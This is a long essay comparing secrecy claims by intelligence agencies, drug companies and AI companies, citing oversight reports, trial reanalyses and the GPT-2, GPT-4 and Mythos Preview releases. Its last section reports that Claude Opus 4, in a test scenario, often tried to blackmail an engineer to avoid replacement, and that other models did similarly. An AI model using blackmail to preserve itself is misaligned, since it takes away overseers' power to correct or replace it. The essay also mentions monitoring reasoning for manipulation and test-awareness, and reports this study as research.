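In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the Supreme Court that newspapers would endanger national security by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court let them publish. In 1989, Griswold wrote in the Washington Post that he had never seen any trace of such a threat. He added, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, that officials classify far too much and that their main concern is "governmental embarrassment". His admission is more credible because it contradicts the case he argued in court, but it covers only what the newspapers printed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, had kept back the volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting diplomacy.

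The second claim concerned phone records. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk, officials began to say that surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar activities. That number also included cases from a separate programme that targeted foreigners' communications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that only 12 of the 54 cases had involved the phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. They had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.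 In 2020, appeal judges who had read the classified record in his case wrote that it was inconsistent with the impression officials had given in public.

Two of the board's five members objected that counting disrupted plots was too narrow a test, because phone records can also reassure investigators that a foreign plot has no American branch. That is a fair point about the programme's value, but it doesn't support the claimed number of disrupted plots. The insiders were right about some things, though. In July 2014 the same board found that the other programme, which was aimed at foreigners, had been valuable and had led to the discovery of previously unknown plots.

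The CIA made similar claims about the harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, that it used on prisoners after the September 2001 attacks. It told the White House, Congress and the public that these methods had saved lives and produced intelligence it could not have got otherwise. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of agency records and examined 20 of the most prominent claimed successes. The committee's study, whose summary came out in December 2014, found every one of the 20 claims wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the success had no connection with what the prisoners said, and in others the CIA already had the information or got it before using the methods. The best-known example is the search for Osama bin Laden. According to the study, the prisoner who gave the most accurate information about the courier who led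 the CIA to bin Laden was Hassan Ghul, and he gave it before interrogators used the harsh methods on him.

In its published reply, the CIA admitted that it had described some cases inaccurately, but insisted that prisoners who underwent the methods had given information that helped stop attacks. It said that another prisoner, Ammar al-Baluchi, was the first to reveal that the courier carried bin Laden's messages, and that he did so after harsh interrogation. The agency also complained that the committee had interviewed none of the officers involved, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the findings. Some of these disputes depend on how much one clue mattered among many, which documents alone may not settle. But the CIA also said in its reply that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained the same information, and if so, it had no basis for telling presidents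 that only these methods could.

### Why opened secrets are a poor sample

These cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that most secrets hide failures. Outsiders see a secret only after someone leaks it, a court or legislature forces it out, or an agency decides that it no longer matters. Leakers and investigators look for wrongdoing, and declassifiers prefer documents that can't hurt anyone, which makes the original secrecy look unnecessary. An agency will fight hardest to keep a file closed when it would expose a living informant in a hostile government, so outsiders are unlikely to learn that the secrecy was justified. A few justified secrets surface after the danger has passed. Britain hid its breaking of German ciphers for almost thirty years after the Second World War, and few people now think that it should have told the public during the fighting.

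But the bias doesn't affect all the evidence equally. *Reynolds* and the Pentagon Papers became famous partly because the secrets turned out badly for the government, so neither is good evidence of how often secrecy is justified. Officials had offered the 54 plots and the 20 interrogation cases as successes, and when an organisation's chosen examples fail, its other examples are probably no better. An agency can reply that its best successes are still too sensitive to mention in public, but the oversight board and the Senate committee both had access to secret files, and the agencies had good reason to point them to stronger cases.

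A random sample of classified documents, read by people with clearances and no stake in the result, would be much better evidence. Classified tests of AI models will have the same problem if only the embarrassing ones or only the reassuring ones become public.

### The rule against hiding embarrassment

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". The rule is hard to enforce because it concerns motive. A report on a failed operation may both embarrass an agency and expose a source, and an official who cites the source will appear to have obeyed the rule, whatever his motive. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 memo on human experiments was unusual because it stated the motive for secrecy.

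Employees with access to a document can challenge its classification, and the order provides for penalties, up to removal, for officials who knowingly break its rules. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A judge hearing a Freedom of Information Act case can consider whether an agency classified something for a forbidden reason, but once the agency has described a plausible harm, suspicion about its motive rarely changes the result.

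Judges still sometimes ask to see the document. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered the government to give him a legal memo on its military strikes against boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, so that he could decide whether to make it public. The ACLU, one of the groups that sued, said in a press release that he rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding the memo (*Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). He had not yet decided whether it was protected as confidential advice to the president. A private reading does not guarantee publication, even when the judges are critical of what they read. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its misuse of the programme aimed at foreigners'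 communications.

The board that checked the 54 plots has become much weaker. In early 2025 President Trump fired its three Democratic members, and two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a judge ruled the firings illegal because a president who could remove members at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, let the firings stand while it considered the case. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor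 Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's ruling ended job protections at independent agencies. As late as November, James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the court should side with the board.

The board needs three members for a quorum, and the firings left it with one, Republican Beth Williams. In remarks that Hendrix reproduces in *Watching the Watchers*, Williams defended the board's independence and pointed out that it had worked with only one or two members before.

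## Drug companies: the claim that open trial data would harm patients

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the European Union, began publishing companies' trial reports in 2016. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides whether their reasons hold up. In the first year, it rejected about three-quarters of the redactions proposed for commercial reasons. Nobody has made a similar count for classified files by checking how many in a random sample deserved to be secret.

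Before then, companies had much more say over what outsiders could read. They said that keeping trial reports closed protected patients, because someone might identify those who had taken part, and careless reanalysis might frighten people off drugs they needed. They also gave a commercial reason, that competitors would exploit the reports.

### What journal articles leave out

A clinical study report is a company's full account, written for regulators, of how it planned and ran a trial and what happened to the patients. It includes the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and many tables of results. The reports average about 2,000 pages, according to *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*.

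A journal article has to leave most of this out, and some of the omissions matter. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone* compares 35 clinical study reports on two antipsychotic drugs with 33 journal publications. It found that 80% of the full reports explained how the researchers kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, compared with 33% of the publications. Staff who know can steer healthier patients towards the drug. The full reports were also more likely to define when an adverse event counted as caused by the drug (86% against 15%).

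Outsiders ask for the full trial report because they need its details to check an article's conclusions, but they often don't get it. German assessors who advise on the value of drugs received no full report for 167 of the 268 trials they were examining, according to *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*.

### Roche and the Tamiflu reports

By the time of the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on stockpiles of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug made by Roche. Health agencies in several countries said it would reduce complications. The US drug regulator, the FDA, had seen the same trials and concluded that Roche had not shown that it did. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of the agencies' claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials. Only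 two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

Doshi and his co-authors were reviewing the drug for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They asked Roche for its data in 2009. In December Roche publicly promised that scientists would have password-protected access to full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be a fraction of the reports. Doshi and colleagues published the reasons Roche gave them before and after that promise, with their replies:

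| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar analysis with the same data | That does not prevent Roche from sharing the data twice |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement | They would have had to keep the data secret, and even the agreement |
| August 2010 | Patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property limited what it could release | These don't seem to apply to protocols and analysis plans, and Roche could anonymise personal data |
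| August 2010 | Some reviewers lacked independence and rigour | Roche did not respond directly to a request for specifics |
| April 2011 | The reviewers had all the detail they needed, and assessing drugs was the regulators' job | They still lacked the trial protocols with their full history of changes |
| January 2012 | Health authorities had access to the full data | The EMA lacked full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for them |

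An organisation can have several good reasons for a refusal, so a new reason doesn't prove that the old one was false. But patient confidentiality was as good a reason in December 2009, when Roche promised the full reports, as it was eight months later. Roche evidently thought then that it could protect patients and still let scientists read the reports. Some of its other requests were fair. For example, it asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan before releasing reports on further trials, which would have made it harder for the reviewers to pick a method that suited a conclusion they already held. The reviewers agreed that the request was reasonable and sent the plan in December 2010.

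Roche supplied the full reports in 2013, more than three years after promising them. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used these reports instead of journal articles and found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about seven days. It did not reduce hospital admissions; the difference from placebo was 0.15 percentage points, well within the range of chance. It prevented pneumonia, as reported by patients or their doctors, in about one patient in a hundred, but this benefit was not significant in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. For every 22 adults treated with the drug, one extra person vomited. The reports therefore gave little support to the belief that had justified the stockpiles.

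Critics objected that the reviewers had counted patients who did not have influenza, since the trials enrolled people with flu-like symptoms. A later analysis, which Roche funded but did not control, found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. *Influenza in long‐term care facilities* reports that the risk of hospital admission in that group was 63% lower with the drug (plausible range 19% to 83%). The Cochrane reviewers distrust this comparison because some trials diagnosed influenza by a rise in antibodies. If the drug dampens that rise, the patients counted as infected in the drug group are not comparable to those in the placebo group.

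There is also evidence from outside the trials. *From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms*, a July 2026 review, cites pooled data on more than 29,000 patients with the 2009 pandemic strain. Those treated early were less likely to die, but doctors chose who got the drug, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that result. Whether Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital is still disputed, but the dispute is now about which patients to count, and outsiders can follow it.

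### Study 329 and teenagers on paroxetine

Study 329, sponsored by SmithKline Beecham (now part of GlaxoSmithKline, or GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article presented the drug as effective and safe for this age group. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a communications company ghostwrote the article and that SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use regulators had not approved. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for suppressing and misreporting its trial data.

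Independent researchers published a reanalysis in the BMJ, a medical journal, in 2015. GSK let them see the original case report forms, on which trial staff had recorded what happened to each patient. They spent about a thousand hours reading the forms of 93 patients, 34% of the total, on a remote screen. This was a form of confidential review, since they could study individual records but not publish them.

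On a standard depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers also counted suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 11 of the 93 teenagers on paroxetine and in at most two of the 87 on placebo. The 2001 article had mentioned five cases on paroxetine, under the heading of emotional lability. The detailed forms let the researchers reclassify events that the original team had given milder labels, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. The researchers concluded that the trial had not shown that paroxetine was effective or safe.

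Reclassifying events takes judgement, and some of the researchers had worked for lawyers suing GSK, so a sceptic could suspect them of choosing the harsher label. That suspicion is harder to sustain for the depression scores, which did not depend on relabelling anything. Other research also gives little reason to think the drug works well at this age. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* reports a comparison of trials in 5,260 young people with depression, in which paroxetine's estimated effect was small and compatible with no effect at all. (The comparison included Study 329, so it isn't fully independent.)

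GSK had kept doctors from learning something that mattered to their patients' safety. Patient privacy does not seem to have required that, because a company can publish the number of suicidal patients in a trial of 275 people without identifying any of them.

### The fear of careless reanalysis

In July 2013 the Guardian obtained a memo from the European and American drug industry associations, EFPIA and PhRMA, about the European Medicines Agency's plans to publish trial reports. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EFPIA and PhRMA Accused of Mobilising Patients Against EU Trial Transparency Plans* (2013) reports that the associations wanted patient groups to warn that "non-scientific re-use of data" could endanger public health. According to PMLive, enlisting patient groups was the first of four parts of a campaign.

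The memo shows that the associations saw political value in having patients make the argument, but not that the argument was false or that patient groups would have been insincere in making it. The associations were also preparing a commitment of their own. The memo opens by announcing that the commitment had been approved, in lines reproduced in 1boringoldman's *in the shadows…* (2014). Three days after the Guardian's story, the associations published joint principles on sharing data, which EFPIA's director general defended in Reuters Events' *The Devil is in the Detail*.

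GSK's diabetes drug Avandia is a fairly good test of the claim that open trial data would harm patients. GSK agreed to post details of its trials online to settle New York's lawsuit over paroxetine. Outsiders pooled results from many Avandia trials, and by 2007 their analyses increasingly suggested that the drug caused heart attacks. Doshi and colleagues consider the disclosure of unpublished results critical to this discovery. The EMA suspended the drug in 2010. But in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its own restrictions, after experts re-examined a large trial and did not find the higher risk of heart attack.

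A company could fairly say that outsiders frightened patients away from a useful drug over a danger that may not exist. But the outsiders had to work with weak evidence, because the main trials had lost track of too many patients and had focused on blood sugar rather than heart attacks and deaths. If the danger had been real, withholding the results would not have made the drug safer. A closer look at patients in a better trial was what cast doubt on the alarm, so the experience supports giving critics more data, with enough detail for others to correct their mistakes.

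### How a regulator came to judge the claims

The EMA used to presume trial reports were confidential. It changed its position after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, closed a November 2010 inquiry into the agency's secrecy. The EMA has since said it does not consider trial data commercially confidential, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*.

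Two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued in 2013 to stop the agency from releasing documents about their drugs for arthritis and lung disease, arguing that the documents were commercially confidential. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after the agency accepted some redactions, and neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether companies can keep such documents secret.

In October 2014 the agency adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes trial reports without waiting for requests. The policy covers the reports, protocols and statistical methods that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug throughout the EU. Companies can propose redactions but have to justify each one.

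The EU's highest court ruled on the underlying claim in January 2020, in cases brought by PTC Therapeutics and by MSD's animal health business. Both companies wanted the court to presume that their entire reports were confidential. They also argued that disclosure would give competitors a "road map" to getting rival products approved, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020). The worry had some basis, since another drug company had requested PTC's report, and one of the court's advisers had recommended setting aside the judgment against PTC, as cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* notes.

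The court rejected both arguments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that, before the agency decides, a company must identify the passages it wants to protect and show how releasing them could "specifically and actually" undermine its interests. PTC had not done so, and the witness statements it produced afterwards came too late. EMA (2020) summarised the test as requiring a company to prove the risk of "a concrete harm". The harm need not have happened already, but it must be reasonably foreseeable. This is a stricter test than American judges usually apply to intelligence agencies.

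### Which redactions the agency accepted

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication, when the agency released more than 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. The agency rejected 76% of the 454 commercial redactions that companies proposed. The redactions it accepted affected 134 pages, or about one in ten thousand.

The agency could give more than one reason for a rejection. In 216 of the 345 rejected cases, the company had not justified its request well enough, and in 172, about half, the information was already public. The redactions the agency accepted mostly covered a product's exact composition, laboratory methods and plans for future development. These details are useful to a competitor, but few would change a doctor's view of whether the drug works.

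Companies may have asked for more redactions than they expected to get, and an agency committed to openness judged their requests, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of all corporate secrecy is unjustified. But the agency's preferences can't explain why companies tried to redact so much information that was already public. Requests later became rarer: companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of the 46 sets of COVID-19 documents published in 2022, and the agency accepted some in three, according to Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*.

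EMA cut back publication under the policy when it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and then suspended it for everything except COVID-19 products. Publication resumed in September 2023 for drugs with new active substances, as EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains. In May 2025 EMA extended the policy to a wider range of new applications, according to *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*, a guide from the software vendor Instem. EMA's plan for the extension, which Quigley (2024) had presented six months earlier in *Clinical data publication*, excluded generic drugs and offered older reports only on request.

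EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* records more than 2.4 million pages published under the policy that year, but doesn't give the share of redactions accepted. People can also request documents that the policy doesn't cover. The agency refused only 14 of the 475 requests it closed in 2025, but it had not started work on another 421. A delay can hinder a reviewer about as much as a refusal. Tom Jefferson, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, asked for reports on HPV vaccines in May 2014 and won an appeal against a refusal on commercial grounds. More than three years after his request, he had 18 incomplete reports, according to *Index of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine industry clinical study programmes*.

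Drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests in 2025, so they were right that competitors would read the documents. They also still sue to block publication. In December 2025, Biohaven asked a court to stop the agency from publishing its assessment of a drug application the company had withdrawn, arguing that the whole document should stay confidential while patent proceedings continue.

### Where patient privacy was a sound reason

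Removing a patient's name doesn't always hide their identity. A report might describe a 71-year-old woman in a small country who entered hospital on a certain date with a rare complication. A neighbour could recognise her and learn about her other illnesses.

*Data privacy protection in scientific publications*, an account of one drug company's practice, offers evidence for this concern. Staff searched the internet for information that someone could combine with the company's journal manuscripts. In several instances, published regulatory documents made it easier to identify a participant. Intelligence agencies make the same mosaic argument, but this company based it on searches its staff had run.

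Anonymisation reduces the danger in steps. The company removes names and patient numbers, then lists the details that could together identify someone, such as age, country and dates of treatment. It considers who might try to identify a patient, perhaps an acquaintance or a researcher trying to show it's possible, and estimates their chance of success. The EMA recommends a maximum probability of 0.09, or about one in eleven. If the risk is higher, the company can replace an exact age with a range, shift the dates, or black out what it can't safely alter.

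*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patients could be identified from the report of a trial of prescription eye drops, with 500 American patients as the targets. The attempt produced six suspected matches, all low-confidence, and each took about 24 hours of work. Some of the researchers worked for Novartis and for an anonymisation company, both of which had an interest in a reassuring result, and patients with a rare disease would probably be easier to identify. The EMA received no reports of anyone identifying a patient in the policy's first year, though someone who did so might keep quiet. It also published one document with redactions that readers could see through. A member of the public noticed the next day, and the agency took the document down within hours.

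Companies also removed more useful information for privacy than for commercial secrecy. In the first year, they blacked out every case narrative, which describes what happened to an individual patient, in 27 of the 54 files. In 11 files they removed adverse reactions throughout the trial reports. With only those documents, no one could have read what had happened to a teenager and decided whether the label fitted, as the reanalysts of Study 329 did.

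Companies can often protect patients without removing so much. In the first year, nearly all the files with patient details relied mainly on blacking them out, and only four of the 54 used a numerical estimate of risk. By 2025, 48 of 92 files used one at least in part. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) outlines new guidance from that May, which tells companies to prefer risk assessment and explains which details to keep or alter so that the reports stay useful. The policy also provides for publishing data on individual patients, but Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* describes this as unlikely to begin soon. Until then, researchers who need such data depend on companies to grant access like GSK's.

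The same guidance allows companies to hide interim results while a trial is running and neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. If they found out that one group was doing better, patients in the other might leave, and the trial might never establish whether the drug works. A committee can monitor the results in confidence during the trial, and the reason for hiding them from everyone else no longer applies once the trial ends.

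## AI companies: withholding models and technical details in the name of safety

A drug company that wants to redact part of a trial report in Europe has to justify it to a regulator, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. They also have more to withhold, because their models can be dangerous as well as the documents about them.

| What a company can withhold | How disclosure could do harm | What outsiders can't check without it |
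|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy | People could run the model without its safeguards | How the model works inside |
| Training details, such as data, methods and computing power | Rivals or hostile states could build a similar model sooner | Whether the data included private or hazardous material |
| Results of safety tests | Attackers would learn which model to try, and for what | Whether the model crossed the company's own danger thresholds |
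| Reasoning records, the text a model writes while it works on a problem | They may contain dangerous steps that the final answer leaves out, and rivals could train on them | Whether the model cheats or recognises that it is in a test |
| Safety research | Some of it describes ways around safeguards | Which flaws the company already knows about |
| The model itself | Anyone could use its dangerous abilities | Whether it can do what the company claims |

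The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can block a user who asks for help with a nerve agent. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply, and the company can't take the copy back. The case is weaker for training details, because turning them into a model takes a great deal of money and hardware. Those who have both are mainly competitors, so a company with a safety reason to hide training details nearly always has a commercial reason too.

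Companies have sometimes admitted that competition is among their reasons for withholding information. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished, and it didn't want users to see it in that state. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the text.

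### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version at once, two larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had already released their own replica, which took about $50,000 of computing.

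OpenAI said at the final release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The delay may have helped by giving researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it can't explain the lack of apparent misuse after August, when anyone could download the copy. The fear was premature but reasonable. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its much stronger models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. None seemed to have gained much of an audience that way.

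OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI did disclose much of the information about GPT-4's dangers, in a long account of its safety tests that included harmful answers from an early version. The details it withheld were mainly ones a competitor would want.

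Within about a year, rivals built models of similar ability to GPT-4 without the technical details OpenAI had withheld. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, and a long paper on how it had trained the model. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to that release. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's safety reason, because one of the feared harms was a faster and more careless race between companies, which no one can trace to a single paper.

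### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It did not offer the model to the public, but gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limiting access to a few major technology companies. Amazon's cloud business, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were among those that used the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

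The stated reason was to protect people from attacks. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to write a fix and get people to install it. If defenders have the model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers find them. This explains the choice of recipients fairly well, since a flaw in a widely used browser or cloud service exposes a very large number of people.

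The restriction could also have served Anthropic, because it signalled to customers and future investors that the company had something its rivals lacked, at a time when few people could test the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who summed up the announcement as "we have this powerful model, but you can’t evaluate it yourself". The sceptic suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

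Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the delay as a sacrifice. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that he said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the decisions Amodei lists came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, partly in ways the public couldn't see. A company can lose months of sales through a delay and still benefit if the reputation it gains is worth more.

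Outsiders were able to check whether the danger was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered all the public evidence its researchers could find and separated two abilities that Anthropic had announced together, finding a software flaw and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out the exact input that crashes a program or lets an intruder take control.

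For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same. Epoch AI found that they were only partly right, because some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

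The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

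Much of this evidence came from Anthropic or from companies it had chosen, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, is more independent. The institute ran its own tests and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

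So Anthropic had a sound reason to restrict the model, although its announcement claimed more than outsiders could confirm. It had less reason to exclude academics and other independent researchers, who could have tested the model on Anthropic's computers under contract, as outside evaluators sometimes do.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the general public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national-security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The release shows that Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary, as a head start for defenders should be, but the head start may have been too short. Organisations were still recording more serious flaws in May than in April, so defenders probably had many left to fix when Fable 5 came out. The public therefore had to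 rely on the safeguards to stop attackers from using it.

### How companies write about safety

*What is Safety?*, by De, Lima and Zou (2026), examines whether the way AI companies write about safety helps them avoid outside control. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 25 relevant documents from each company. Collection ended in July 2025, well before Mythos. They coded the 75 documents by hand, first for what the companies discuss and then for how they discuss it, a method called critical discourse analysis.

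De and colleagues found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but seldom specify who should answer for harm that has already happened. The companies welcome regulation in general but ask for few specific rules. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also present safety as a process that never ends, which the researchers think gives them leeway for failures. They conclude that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

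The study can show what companies emphasise and leave out, but it can't show why. A company would ask for "surgical" rules whether it wanted weak ones or feared that badly drafted rules would discredit good ones. The researchers acknowledge that they saw only public documents and that their readings are interpretive. For example, Google wrote that for some uses of AI it would be "undemocratic" to let companies set the standards alone. The researchers read this as strengthening Google's authority, because it treats such cases as exceptions. That may be right, but if even a concession counts as evidence that a company is claiming power, it's hard to see what the company could have written that would count as evidence against it.

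Anthropic has compared safety testing for AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Government inspectors can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, so a company that uses this comparison, whatever its motives, has little basis for objecting to inspectors with similar powers.

### Scores for openness

Two indexes measure what companies disclose. For one of them, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

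| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

Most of the companies got a better grade for sharing information than overall. But the information grade partly measures how companies deal with the institute itself. Two of its ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

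The companies at the bottom of the index include DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish their weights. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, and that having a few companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Mistral has a point, since anyone can test a model whose weights are public. But published weights don't show what tests the company ran before release or what it planned to do if the model failed them.

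The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, although new questions and newly included companies make the two years hard to compare. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM doesn't make the most capable models, so it had less to fear from attackers or competitors if it disclosed details. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Secrecy about use is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can publish totals of what people use a model for without helping anyone misuse it.

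AI companies sometimes delay or skip safety reports without claiming that doing so protects anyone. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI never issued a safety report for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That may be true, but readers would have looked for the evidence in a safety report, so without one they had to take OpenAI's word for it.

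### Safety research that stays private

Critics also complain that companies withhold their safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

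Secrecy of this kind can cause the harm that companies say they want to prevent. If one company finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users and keeps it private, people who use other companies' models go without the protection. Outside researchers may also spend months repeating the work.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A paper on how to defeat a safeguard can help people defeat it until the company fixes it. Some methods for supervising models also make them more capable, so publishing those methods might speed up a race that the researchers want to slow down. Many other results probably stay private because they are too minor to justify the weeks it takes to write a paper.

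A company can also avoid bad publicity by not publishing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, in an invented scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Many headlines treated this as a scandal about Claude, although later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A rival that had found the same behaviour and not published it would have avoided such coverage. French-Owen's remark and the DeepMind report don't show how often companies withhold research for this reason. Finding out would require comparing a company's internal list of finished studies with its published papers, to see whether embarrassing results were missing more often than reassuring ones.

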